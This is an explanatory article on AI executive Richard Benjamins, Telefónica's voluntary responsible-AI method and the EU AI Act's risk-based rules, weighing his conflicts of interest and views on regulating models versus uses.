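# Richard Benjamins on the EU AI Act and risk-based regulation

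## Who Richard Benjamins is and what the EU AI Act requires

Richard Benjamins is an artificial intelligence (AI) executive who led responsible AI at Telefónica, the Spanish telecoms company, until March 2024. Businesses use "responsible AI" to mean the principles, checks and staff they use to try to prevent their AI systems from causing harm. Benjamins has spoken and written about the European Union's AI Act, first as an executive at a company that would have to comply with it and later as co-head of a firm that sells compliance help. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI. It takes a risk-based approach, placing heavier duties on companies and public bodies when their uses of AI could do more harm.

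### Posts and interests

Benjamins has a doctorate in cognitive science. Before his corporate career, he held academic posts in Amsterdam, Paris and São Paulo and co-founded the start-up iSOCO in 1999, according to the World Economic Forum's profile page, *Richard Benjamins*. The page also lists ten years in executive jobs on data and analytics at Telefónica and a period as group chief data officer of the insurer AXA. At Telefónica he was Chief AI and Data Strategist and then Chief Responsible AI Officer, and he founded its "AI for Society and Environment" area.

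The profile also credits him with a "pivotal role" in Telefónica's approach to ethical AI. *Richard Benjamins*, a speaker biography from the mobile industry trade fair MWC Barcelona, has almost the same sentence, which suggests that he supplied the text to both organisations. The biographies are good evidence of the posts he has held, but weaker evidence of his influence.

As a regulated company with a large workforce and a consumer business, Telefónica had reason to want a short list of high-risk uses and modest paperwork. It also had some reason to welcome the Act, because it already ran a voluntary internal method for checking its AI systems. A law requiring such checks would add less expense for Telefónica than for a company that had none, and would make its competitors pay for them too.

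Benjamins co-founded OdiseIA, a Spanish observatory of the social and ethical effects of AI. Some biographies call him its vice president and others its chief executive, and the World Economic Forum's page lists both titles. An advocacy body of this kind benefits when the public is concerned about AI and lawmakers listen to it. Benjamins held his OdiseIA role while Telefónica still employed him, so remarks he made under OdiseIA's name in those years also came from a Telefónica executive.

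He has advised institutions that wrote the rules, as an external expert for the European Parliament's AI Observatory and as a member of a European Commission group on how companies should share data with governments. He also co-founded and co-chaired the business council for the AI ethics recommendation of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Through the council, companies could comment on the recommendation, which governments had adopted. None of the biographies mentions him drafting any part of the Act.

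Benjamins's commercial interest is clearest at RAIght.ai. MWC Barcelona's page lists him as the firm's "CEO and Founder" in its heading and as co-CEO in its text. IRCAI's *RAIGHT AI* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of AI projects from a research centre in Ljubljana under UNESCO's auspices, describes the firm's product as a governance platform that helps organisations identify, assess and reduce the risks of their AI systems. It uses guided processes and automated benchmarking, and is based on the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. The firm aims the platform at regulated sectors such as healthcare, finance and public administration, where each new duty that a bank or hospital has to document is a possible reason to buy it. The entry lists the firm's needs as funding, customers and public exposure.

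These interests conflict, which matters when weighing what he says. A complaint about the cost of compliance deserves more weight from someone who sells compliance tools than from an officer of a company that has to comply, while praise for binding rules deserves more weight from the officer.

### Where his views are on record

The best evidence of Benjamins's views is what he signed or said himself. His author page on Telefónica's site (*Richard Benjamins*) shows nine publications under his name. He has also co-written papers, spoken at conferences and given interviews. The MIT Sloan Management Review has a page for him (*Richard Benjamins*) as a member of its responsible AI panel, whose members vote on statements from the magazine and add signed comments. He disagreed with one statement that most responsible-AI programmes were unprepared for the risks of new generative tools.

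These sources are not all equally direct evidence of his views. A panel vote is his alone, but he was answering someone else's question. A joint paper shows what he was willing to sign, which may be less than he thought or slightly different from it. If an article appeared on an employer's website, the employer has presumably read it.

Telefónica's principles and policy papers that do not carry Benjamins's name record the company's position. His job title makes it likely that he contributed to some of them, but that is no evidence that he agreed with a given sentence in them.

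### From guidelines to law

The Act grew out of voluntary guidance. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel appointed by the Commission, published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. In its White Paper of February 2020, the Commission suggested mandatory requirements for high-risk applications. That October, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, EU leaders asked the Commission to define high-risk systems clearly and objectively. The Commission proposed the regulation in April 2021.

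Three years of negotiation followed. According to European Sources Online, the Council, where national governments sit, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, the Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, and the two reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023. The Parliament endorsed the compromise on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act was published in the Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Benjamins had left his Telefónica post in March, so everything he said about the Act as a Telefónica officer came before it was in force, and for most of that time its wording was still changing.

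The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and to give companies one set of rules across the single market. These aims sometimes conflict. To keep the rules uniform, the Act stops member states from adding their own restrictions unless it explicitly allows them. Recital 7 in the preamble states that the rules for high-risk systems should take the 2019 guidelines into account.

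### Four levels of risk

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The legislators did most of the sorting in advance by listing uses of AI, so a company first checks whether its own use is on a list. It does not normally work out the probability and severity of a harm to learn which rules apply to it.

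The Act's highest risk category is prohibited practices, of which social scoring is the best-known example. Article 5 forbids systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personality if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. The ban doesn't cover ordinary credit scores, which are lawful but treated as high-risk. The 2024 text had eight prohibitions. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added a ninth, against systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

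High-risk systems are lawful if they meet set requirements. A system can land in this group by two routes under Article 6:

- It is a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU product law. The European Commission gives robot-assisted surgery as an example.
- Its use appears in Annex III, a list that covers areas such as education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs belongs here.

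Under the second route, a system on the list is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgment itself and, under the 2024 text, must document it, register the system and show the documentation to the authorities if they ask. This exception does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them, as a tool that ranks applicants usually would.

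The next level is the transparency duties in Article 50. A chatbot must tell people they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it. The European institutions usually draw the levels as a pyramid, which doesn't show that one system can have duties from more than one level. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants may have to meet both the disclosure duty and the full high-risk requirements.

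The Act leaves all other AI systems largely unregulated. Spam filters are the standard example, and the Commission puts the vast majority of AI systems now used in the EU in this group. These systems are still subject to Article 4, on AI literacy, which applies at every risk level. The 2024 version required companies to ensure, as best they could, that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. The 2026 amendment softened this, requiring companies only to support the development of that understanding.

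### Provider and deployer

Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider. This is the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. If a software house sells a CV-sorting tool to a telecoms company, the software house is the provider and the telecoms company is the deployer.

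Before the first sale, the software house needs a risk management system, training data of adequate quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for the buyer, and acceptable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. It must then demonstrate through a conformity assessment that the tool meets the requirements, sign a declaration, affix the CE mark, and register the tool in an EU database. It must keep the documentation for ten years and the logs under its control for at least six months.

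The provider and the telecoms company share responsibility for human oversight. Article 14 requires the provider to design the tool so that a person can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The telecoms company must assign that person, monitor the tool in use and report serious incidents. A recruiter who accepts every ranking would defeat the purpose of oversight. Under the Act, the overseer should stay aware of this tendency, called automation bias.

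One company can be both provider and deployer. The definition of "putting into service" includes a system that an organisation supplies for its own use, so a telecoms company that builds a CV sorter for its own personnel department holds both roles. A firm with its own data scientists may therefore have much more to comply with. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to August 2028 for products.

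### General-purpose models and systemic risk

A law that classifies AI by use is hard to apply to a large language model, because the same model can draft a poem or screen a job applicant. The Commission's first draft based duties on intended use, as the law firm CMS recounts in *General purpose AI models and measures in support of innovation* (2024). Lawmakers added separate rules for models only after generative AI had spread. There was a long dispute over whether the law should regulate models at all or only their uses.

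The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into many other products. CMS found this close to circular, with some justice. Under Article 53 the provider of such a model has four duties:

- keep technical documentation on its training, testing and evaluation for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations
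- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Open-source models whose weights anyone can download and modify are exempt from the first two duties, unless they carry systemic risk. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the products that rely on them. A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act calls "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission designates it as equivalent.

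CMS thought the phrase "high-impact capabilities" too broad and welcomed the numerical threshold that comes with it. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which is ten trillion trillion elementary calculations. This number is a proxy, because it measures the computation used in training, and a developer with better methods can get the same ability with less computation. The Act allows for error in both directions. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission must also revise the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. It was still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which follows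 the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

Article 55 requires providers in this class to take extra steps. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from intrusion. The evaluation must include deliberate attacks on the model to find its weaknesses. Until a European standard exists, providers may show compliance by following a code of practice, so the binding law leaves room for voluntary commitments.

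For a company like Telefónica, many of the obligations in this layer apply to its suppliers. If it builds a CV sorter on another firm's language model, that firm must give it documentation about the model. The sorter is still a high-risk system, and the company that puts it into service under its own name is responsible for it.

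## 2019 to early 2021: voluntary company rules before the draft law

Telefónica published its AI principles in October 2018, six months before the Commission's expert group issued its guidelines and two and a half years before the Commission proposed the Act. By April 2019 Benjamins was the company's "Data & AI Ambassador", according to *Dr. Richard Benjamins*, Huawei's page for a podcast interview. He had to work out which AI problems a company should take on by itself, and how to get product teams to deal with them.

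### Which problems a company can take on

By 2020, one public directory listed the AI principles of more than 80 organisations. In a short conference paper, *Towards organizational guidelines for the responsible use of AI*, Benjamins (2020) proposed sorting the concerns behind such principles on a chart with two axes.

Benjamins placed AI issues on a chart with two axes. The first runs from matters for governments to matters on which a single organisation can act. He put lethal autonomous weapons, legal liability, the future of work and the concentration of wealth towards the government end, and privacy, security, fairness and transparency towards the organisation end. The second axis separates intended from unintended consequences. Bias is usually unintended, because a model learns it from old data without anyone noticing. Intended consequences follow from an explicit decision to use AI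 for good or bad, and he thought organisations could control those anyway. He therefore advised organisations to write their principles for the quarter of the chart that covers unintended consequences they can act on.

This advice was about the purpose of principles. Benjamins also saw intended harm as a danger, and the abstract of his talk *Artificial Intelligence: blessing or curse?* (2020) warns of negative consequences "intended or unintended". The paper adds that as organisations get better at mitigating side effects, the ones that keep appearing may come to count as intended. For example, a company that has measured a bias and leaves it in place has made a decision about it.

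The last step is to choose between principles that cover everything an AI system needs, including safety, and principles that cover only problems specific to AI. Telefónica chose the latter. *Responsible AI by Design in Practice* (Benjamins, Barbado and Sierra, 2019) explains that the company had no AI principle for safety or robustness because those concerns, though important for things like mobile antennas, were not specific to AI.

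### Preparation for law, or a replacement for it

Organisations that follow the approach "will be well-prepared" if regulation comes, according to the 2020 paper's abstract. This treats company rules as preparation for regulation, and Benjamins's other texts of the period suggest the same view. The 2019 paper gives "potential future regulation" as one reason to make staff aware of AI's risks. In *From AI Principles to Responsible AI*, an undated post on Telefónica's site, Benjamins called company principles a "very relevant step" but wrote that governments and international institutions had to act on matters beyond any one organisation, starting with liability for autonomous systems. He was speaking for his employer there ("In Telefonica, we consider"), so the post reflects the company's position as much as his own.

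Liability is on the government side of his chart, though. He assigned bias and opaque decisions to companies, and neither paper calls for or argues against a law requiring checks on them. Whatever he intended, the company's method was the only AI-specific check on those problems until a law arrived. The chart doesn't show whether he wanted such a law, because a company can be well placed to fix a problem and still need a legal duty to make it do so. Privacy, for example, is at the company end of the chart, yet the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, had bound companies since 2018.

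Benjamins's evidence for "well-prepared" was weak. He cited his discussions with organisations, the pilot of the Commission's assessment list, and several members of the Commission's expert group who had confirmed the approach's value. None of this tested readiness for a law, and in 2020 there was no draft law to test it against. The Act later required high-risk systems to be robust, and robustness was one of the subjects Telefónica had left out of its principles.

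His article *A choices framework for the responsible use of AI*, published in the first volume of *AI and Ethics* in 2021, is about decisions inside an organisation. He argued that organisations that build or apply AI have choices that make its use more or less responsible, though the press often leads people to think that AI is ethical or unethical in itself. A methodical approach to those choices should produce better decisions. Of three bad choices covered in his references, only Amazon's was corrected by the organisation itself, which scrapped its recruiting tool after finding that it was biased against women. Journalists exposed the problems of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and a Dutch court stopped the government from using software to detect welfare fraud.

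The popular book that Benjamins wrote in 2020 with Idoia Salazar, another co-founder of OdiseIA, contains little about law. The contents list of *El mito del algoritmo* ("The myth of the algorithm") has headings on killer robots, jobs, robot love and the singularity, but none on regulation. In a passage on false news, Benjamins and Salazar judged the efforts of Facebook and Google insufficient and stressed educating readers as the remedy. Their next book, *El algoritmo y yo* ("The algorithm and I", Anaya Multimedia), has a section called "¿Regular la IA?" ("Regulate AI?") and another on the Commission's proposal. The Commission had made its proposal by then, so the new headings are weak evidence of a change of opinion.

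### The five parts of Responsible AI by Design

In 2019, Benjamins and colleagues set out a method called Responsible AI by Design for applying Telefónica's principles in daily work. They modelled it on "privacy by design", the practice of building data protection into a product from the start.

The principles come first and commit Telefónica to AI that is fair, transparent and explainable, "human-centric" (under human control and compatible with human rights), and private and secure by design. They also apply to AI that the company buys from others.

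Training starts with the people who design or buy AI systems, then extends to others, including call-centre staff who may have to answer customers' questions about AI. The company's online course takes about an hour. A later company document, Telefónica's *Approach to the Responsible Use of AI*, adds a shorter version with three ten-minute modules, and workshops for each business unit that uses AI. The document has no date or named author, but it mentions COVID-19 and lists papers by Benjamins from 2020.

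The questionnaire turns each principle into questions, 12 in all, that the manager responsible for a product must answer online. The manager then gets an email with recommendations and a list of issues to resolve, and Telefónica keeps the completed forms. Benjamins pointed out that the Commission's own assessment list contained questions but no recommendations.

Some of the questions are impossible to answer without software. Telefónica used open-source tools such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 and built others, including Luca Ethics, which measures and reduces bias in models that sort people into classes.

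The last part is governance, meaning who is responsible for what. Benjamins and colleagues wrote that "as a start, self-control is more effective than control through specific committees". In their view, committees slow down innovation, and there was market demand for adding AI to products quickly. Telefónica would leave as much responsibility as possible with product teams and help them when a question raised concern.

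This was more concrete than much of what other companies had. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) criticized companies for less often explaining how they would follow their principles. SAP had planned an ethics steering committee and IBM gave its staff recommended actions and questions, but the documents from Tieto, Futurice and Salesforce contained only abstract commitments.

### An illustration: scoring customers for handset credit

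The following case is invented. Telefónica's document shows only a sample of the 12 questions, so those below are inferred from the principles.

A telecoms company wants a model that predicts which customers will pay for a phone in instalments. The product manager fills in the questionnaire while the system is still being designed. Under fairness, she has to consider whether the model could disadvantage a protected group. She has left out ethnic origin, but the data includes postcode, which may stand in for it. Benjamins and colleagues warned that deleting a sensitive variable may achieve little because of such proxies.

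A data scientist builds a trial version and tests it on past customers, 1,000 from each of two groups. Luca Ethics adjusts the score needed for approval separately for each group until customers who would pay have the same chance of approval in both. This standard is called equal opportunity.

| | Group A | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 800 | 600 | 600 |
| Would pay and approved | 720 (90%) | 420 (70%) | 540 (90%) |
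| Would not pay | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Would not pay but approved | 40 (20%) | 40 (10%) | 100 (25%) |
| All approved | 760 (76%) | 460 (46%) | 640 (64%) |

After the adjustment, reliable customers in both groups have a 90% chance of approval, but the model still fails other reasonable standards. "Independence" requires equal overall approval rates, and these are 76% and 64%. "Separation" also requires equal error rates among people who would not pay, and these are 20% and 25%. "Sufficiency" requires that an approval mean the same in both groups, but 95% of approved customers in group A would pay, compared with 84% in group B. The 2019 paper acknowledges that no model can meet all three standards at once, which is true whenever the groups pay at different rates and the model makes mistakes. The company therefore has to choose between them. The adjustment also requires the company to know each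 customer's group, and the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnic origin.

For transparency, the manager must be able to tell a rejected customer what data the model used and roughly why the application was refused. The 2019 paper treats the GDPR as requiring an explanation whenever a company uses personal data. This overstates the law, which requires one for automated decisions, though an automatic refusal of credit would probably qualify. For human control, she might let staff overturn a score. For privacy and security, the questionnaire refers her to the data protection officer and the head of information security.

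She is still unsure about the postcodes, so at level one she asks the Responsible AI Champion, the contact person for questions about AI and ethics. If they cannot resolve it, the case goes to level two, a group of experts from different departments who look for a solution with her. If the issue could damage the company's reputation, it goes to level three, the Responsible Business Office, where the global heads of the relevant departments meet.

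### Companies as judges of their own products

In this illustration the system works because the manager has a doubt. Another manager, sure that postcodes are harmless and keen to launch before Christmas, could fill in the same form and stop at level one. In Telefónica's document, escalation begins with the manager's own unresolved doubt. Benjamins described it slightly differently, writing that it begins when the questionnaire "reveals issues", which suggests that an answer can trigger it. The company can inspect the stored forms later, but the document does not assign anyone to read them, and no one outside the company takes part in the process.

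The experts at level two have no stated power to stop a product. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) is an interview study of people who work on responsible AI in industry. Its early findings were presented at a workshop at a machine learning conference, where the first recommendation was to create a veto power at different levels of an organisation. A veto protects people only if the employer tolerates its use. When the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020, she said the company had fired her, while Google said she had resigned.

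*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2019 survey that Benjamins co-wrote with Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, recommends balancing the cultural change that AI principles demand against the technology, policies and resources a company already has. This is sensible management advice, but it lets each company set its own standard, and a company that has spent little on checks can conclude that little is feasible.

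Critics of voluntary codes also make a political objection, that a company with published principles can tell lawmakers the problem is under control and they should wait. This is often called "ethics washing". The texts Benjamins signed in these years contain no such request, and the Commission suggested mandatory requirements in February 2020 despite company codes. But a company can benefit from the impression that the problem is under control without anyone asking lawmakers to wait, and his papers, with their Telefónica addresses, helped create that impression.

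The best argument for self-regulation is that it could start years before the law. Telefónica had principles in 2018 and a working method by 2019, while the Act's duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III will not apply until December 2027. Over those nine years, the realistic alternative to a company checking its own scoring model was often no check at all before launch. People inside the company also see a product at the design stage, when it is easier to change. These are good reasons to have the method, but they give little reason to think it is enough. The 2019 and 2020 papers don't report how many products went through the questionnaire, how many cases reached level two, or whether Telefónica ever withdrew anything. The claim that self-control works better than committees starts with "We believe" and is not backed by data.

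Benjamins later conceded much of the point in his answers for the MIT Sloan Management Review panel, which are undated, though the page lists a book of his from 2021. He agreed that mature responsible-AI programmes minimise failures, but said that detecting a failure does not prevent it, because the organisation still has to act. He thought mature organisations probably would, but saw no guarantee, "especially when the 'failure' is beneficial for the business model". The page still lists him at Telefónica, so he had nothing obvious to gain from the admission. In his other answers, he left open what should happen next, saying in one that a company should keep a product off the market if it cannot mitigate the problem, and in another that it must make an explicit, risk-based decision on whether to continue.

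The handset model shows how such a failure could be profitable. Correcting the model's bias brings in 120 more reliable customers from group B and 60 more who will not pay. If each default costs the company more than twice what it earns from a reliable customer, the correction loses money. A manager who knows this and keeps the old threshold has no doubt to escalate, and her superiors at level three would hear of it only if someone thought it might harm the company's reputation. Her decision makes the bias an intended consequence, and Benjamins had advised companies not to write their principles for intended consequences.

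## April 2021 to 2023: judging risk by use, from the draft law to generative AI

The Commission published its draft law on 21 April 2021, and Telefónica responded soon afterwards in an unsigned post on its website, *A fit for purpose and borderless European Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. The company welcomed the plan to make duties depend on the risk of each use. It complained mainly that the list of high-risk uses was too coarse and would catch fairly harmless systems. It also worried that outside assessors would see source code and training data.

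Telefónica asked for a narrower definition of AI in *Keys to the new European Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a summary of a class by the company's head of public policy, Gonzalo López-Barajas. The draft defined AI by a list of techniques that included ordinary statistics. Any company that had to comply might have asked for the same, and neither post shows whether Benjamins agreed.

Benjamins left less of a record of his own reaction. In *El algoritmo y yo*, his 2022 book with Idoia Salazar, the section on the Commission's proposal includes a guest essay by Lorenzo Cotino Hueso, according to the contents list in Anaya Multimedia's sample. Cotino, a professor of constitutional law, coordinated OdiseIA's legal work, and his essay can't be taken as evidence of Benjamins's views.

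Elsewhere in the book, Benjamins and Salazar asked what companies should do when they find that a product limits people's freedom, for example through addiction or viral false news. They wrote that no company had explicitly answered this question. They mentioned the many voluntary ethical codes and the regulation that would soon arrive, without saying which they trusted more.

### Telefónica's position in 2023

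Telefónica's public policy department set out the company's position in a 2023 paper, *Artificial Intelligence: innovation, ethics, and regulation*. A company blog post with the same title appeared in the week of the Parliament's vote that June. Telefónica wanted international guidelines from bodies such as the OECD, self-regulation by companies, and a law that classified uses by risk. It argued that rules applying before a product reaches the market should cover only high-risk uses, and that self-regulation should take priority over law where possible.

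Telefónica gave four reasons for self-regulation: technology moves faster than legislation, general rules fit a complex technology badly, voluntary checks cost less for uses that are not high-risk, and self-regulation never weakens the protection of people's rights. The negotiations support the first reason, since Parliament had to add a category for foundation models, the large models behind tools such as ChatGPT, two years after the draft. The fourth reason holds when company rules add to the law, but if they replace it, people lose a claim they could enforce in court.

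The paper also shows what the company stood to gain from a use-based law. Telefónica wanted AI in digital infrastructure treated as low-risk, arguing that it could not affect anyone's health, safety or rights. That claim is too sweeping, because networks carry emergency calls and the paper's own examples include a "360-degree view" of each customer, which clearly affects privacy. Annex III of the final Act covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure. Software that only improves network speed would normally fall outside it, so the company got part of what it wanted.

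The paper quotes Benjamins once, as saying that AI is neither responsible nor irresponsible until someone applies it. Telefónica recommended that the law regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. His remark is compatible with that recommendation, but it is about where responsibility arises inside a company. Someone could accept it and still want legal duties for the firms that build models.

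He made a more careful claim about Telefónica's exposure on a panel in Brussels in January 2024, after the political deal on the Act. According to Telefónica's *The Infinite Possibilities of AI Unleashed*, he said the company was "not very exposed" to high-risk uses in its dealings with customers. This allows for exceptions, probably including a model that scores customers for handset credit, since credit scoring is high-risk. His remark also did not cover AI that the company might use on its own staff and job applicants.

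Telefónica had by then made its internal checks more formal. In *An Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework at Telefónica*, which names no author, the company announced a rule it had approved on 1 December 2023, about a week before the Council and the Parliament reached their deal. The rule, which followed a pilot that began in 2022, binds the group's companies and employees. Each business area must categorise the AI systems it develops, buys, uses or sells, and apply the requirements for each category. The compliance department manages the process. The 2023 position paper describes internal audits and a register of systems as parts of the same model.

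The register could fix a weakness of the earlier questionnaire process, in which a case was escalated mainly when a manager had doubts. A manager now has to declare a system even if she has no doubts about it. But her own business area still chooses the category, and ethics experts join the decision only "where needed". The company planned to introduce the rule gradually, so its approval in December 2023 doesn't show that all of this was in place.

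### One model, several assessments

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made it harder to judge AI by its use, because one model now had thousands of uses. Benjamins thought the existing method could still work. In his undated answer for the MIT Sloan Management Review panel, he wrote that a responsible-AI programme should treat generative AI like any other system and assess it in a particular context. A company that puts the same model into several applications must therefore assess it in each one. If it assesses the model alone, its verdict will be "either too restrictive or too permissive".

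Suppose a company knows that a model gets 3% of its answers wrong. Approving it for every use would include a medical chatbot whose errors could injure people, while rejecting it would also rule out a drafting tool whose users check every line. Benjamins and Salazar make a related point about Covid-19 tests in *El algoritmo y yo*. A false positive confines one household for no reason, while a false negative lets an infected person go out and infect many others. An overall error rate doesn't distinguish between more and less harmful errors, and a company can weigh that difference only once it knows what the system is for.

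Benjamins gave three examples of uses that need separate assessments: a medical chatbot, answers to questions about public services, and automatic form filling. He didn't classify them under the Act. Their classification under the text adopted in 2024 depends on details that his short descriptions don't include.

| Use | Facts that keep the duties light | Facts that make it high-risk |
|---|---|---|
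| Medical chatbot | It books appointments or gives general health information | Its maker intends it to guide diagnosis or treatment, and medical-device law requires an outside assessment; or it sorts emergency patients by urgency |
| Answers about public services | It explains which documents to bring and when to apply | A public authority, or a firm acting for one, uses it to assess who qualifies for essential benefits |
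| Form filling | It copies details that a person has supplied into the right boxes | It works in an Annex III area and evaluates the person, for instance by scoring job applicants from their forms |

Both chatbots must also disclose that they are machines. A simple form filler may have no duties beyond those that apply to all AI.

A system's classification normally depends on the purpose its provider intends, so a general chatbot does not become a medical device when someone asks it about chest pain. But under Article 25, a hospital that gives a general tool a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. In that respect the Act closely fits Benjamins's view, because a new use can change the legal position without any change to the model.

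The Act identifies risk from a list, while Benjamins wanted a company to ask in each case how severe, widespread and likely the consequences of a failure would be. For example, the public-services chatbot could give a wrong deadline and cause a family to lose a benefit. Under the Act, it would still be a chatbot with a disclosure duty. An honest use-case assessment would probably catch the problem, so a company following his approach can have to do more than the law requires, although nobody outside the company can enforce it.

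Human-rights groups objected more broadly to sorting uses by risk. Access Now, which had called for "red lines" against uses incompatible with human rights, wrote in *EU takes minimal steps to regulate harmful AI systems*, published the day the draft appeared, that the draft fell short of the minimum needed to safeguard those rights. Global Partners Digital's *First thoughts on the European Commission's AI Regulation* (2021) called the draft a positive step with failings.

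The case for red lines is that each person has rights, which a regulator should not trade for benefits to others or ignore because few people are affected. Sorting systems by risk can encourage regulators to make such trades. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes how the Act lets low-risk systems reach the market without regulatory interference, which preserves AI's economic benefits. The Act then offers little help to someone whose rights a "low-risk" system violates.

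Defenders of the Act can reply that it bans some practices outright and that privacy and discrimination law still apply to every system. This is fair when victims know what happened to them, but many people never learn that software played a part in a decision. Benjamins included human rights and redress among the questions a company should ask. In another panel answer, however, he allowed a company that cannot mitigate the harm to make a "risk-based" decision on whether to continue. Advocates of red lines reject that kind of weighing.

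### Tools from other companies

A company can assess a use properly only if it knows enough about the system, and companies buy much of their AI from others. The magazine's panel also voted on whether responsible-AI programmes effectively address the risks of third-party tools. Benjamins strongly agreed that they do, but his comment described what programmes should do and gave no evidence that they were effective. He wrote that they must consider the whole value chain, including open-source components and AI that companies rent through the cloud, and noted that the European law separates the responsibilities of providers and users.

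He compared the problem to carbon accounting, in which a company reports its own emissions as scope 1 and those of its value chain as scope 3. Scope 3 is usually larger, and he expected third-party AI to account for a significant share of the ethical and social impact too. A company can't report its suppliers' emissions well unless they provide figures, which suggests a similar difficulty with third-party AI.

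Telefónica's AI principles require suppliers to adopt them or similar ones, and commit the company to checking the logic and data that providers use. Telefónica could probably insist on this with a small software company, but a large model developer with customers worldwide has much less reason to open its training data to one telecoms company. If the law required the developer to supply documentation, Telefónica would get information that it might not obtain by contract.

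Benjamins seems to have valued this too. On the Brussels panel he stressed that transparency requirements could make compliance easier and help divide responsibilities between users, developers and intermediaries. Assessing use cases requires some transparency of this kind, because a deployer that knows nothing about a model's training or limits can only test it from the outside.

### A call for "Dutch sobriety"

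Benjamins's longest statement on generative AI from this period is an essay in Spanish, published around mid-2023 in Bifurcaciones' magazine issue *Inteligencia Artificial*. Its title calls for "a little Dutch sobriety" amid the alarm about generative AI. He was responding to two public appeals. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in developing models more powerful than GPT-4. In a separate statement, AI researchers and executives said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

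Benjamins wrote that ChatGPT could produce huge amounts of disinformation and influence elections, and that doctors and lawyers might be tempted to use it in their work. Invented facts are a minor problem for an expert who recognises them, but a serious one for a school pupil writing about an unfamiliar subject. He also said that nobody could tell with scientific certainty whether a great disaster was coming.

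Benjamins began his argument for calm by explaining how the technology works. A language model learns by predicting missing words in huge amounts of text, and it answers a question by predicting the words that should follow it. He concluded that it has no understanding, common sense, intentions or ability to reason, even if it appears to. He acknowledged that others expected such abilities to emerge in very large models, and called his disagreement one more opinion.

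From this he argued that the consequences of generative AI depend on the people and organisations that apply it. Large companies, which he called monopoly owners of the technology, instruct their systems to make money. This is lawful but can have harmful side effects. He said the companies should prevent or at least reduce these effects or, better still, ask the right questions before each use. A malicious person could do harm regardless of the law, and would then be the cause. He concluded that companies should reflect on the risks without turning to science-fiction films and stopping everything.

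A system can be dangerous without consciousness or understanding if it can carry out harmful tasks, so knowing that a model predicts words is little help in judging what it can do. Benjamins's confidence that these models could not reason also looks misplaced now that later ones solve hard problems and carry out long tasks by themselves. Responsibility may still lie with people, but they include the people who trained the model, who made their choices before anyone else picked a use.

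His own example of disinformation shows why this matters. Someone who wants to spread many false stories during an election won't fill in an ethics questionnaire, but the developer can make the model harder to misuse, and a law can require the developer to try to do so.

### Whether to regulate models or uses

The EU's negotiators faced this question in 2023. In his essay, Benjamins credits the EU with being the first organisation to recognise the risks of generative AI. He also describes the draft's new "foundation model" category, but doesn't say there whether he thought it was a good idea. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) described the attempt to fit general-purpose systems into the law as putting "a square peg into a round hole". The draft relied on a product's intended purpose, and a general-purpose system has no single purpose.

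The negotiators started from much the same premise as Benjamins. The risks of general-purpose AI depend so much on context that it fits no single risk category, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Benjamins concluded that companies should assess each use, while the negotiators kept their rules for uses and added a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

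A risk that depends on context can still be partly caused by the model. If a model handles a regional dialect badly, the flaw may do no harm in a drafting tool but great harm in a service that sorts emergency patients. Use-case assessment is the right way to tell those situations apart, but the flaw is the same in every product. Hundreds of deployers would each have to discover it with less information than the developer has, and most could not correct it in the model.

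Benjamins later described the market in a way that strengthens this case. In *Telco to techco*, a Mobile Europe interview given after he left Telefónica, he compared large language models to the public cloud, a service that most companies would rent and build on. He advised telecoms companies against creating their own models because they could hardly keep up with the big developers' spending. If most companies build on the same few models, their products also inherit those models' flaws. The European Commission similarly observes that only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, at an estimated training cost of tens of millions of euros or more. Duties on those companies therefore affect the many products built on their models.

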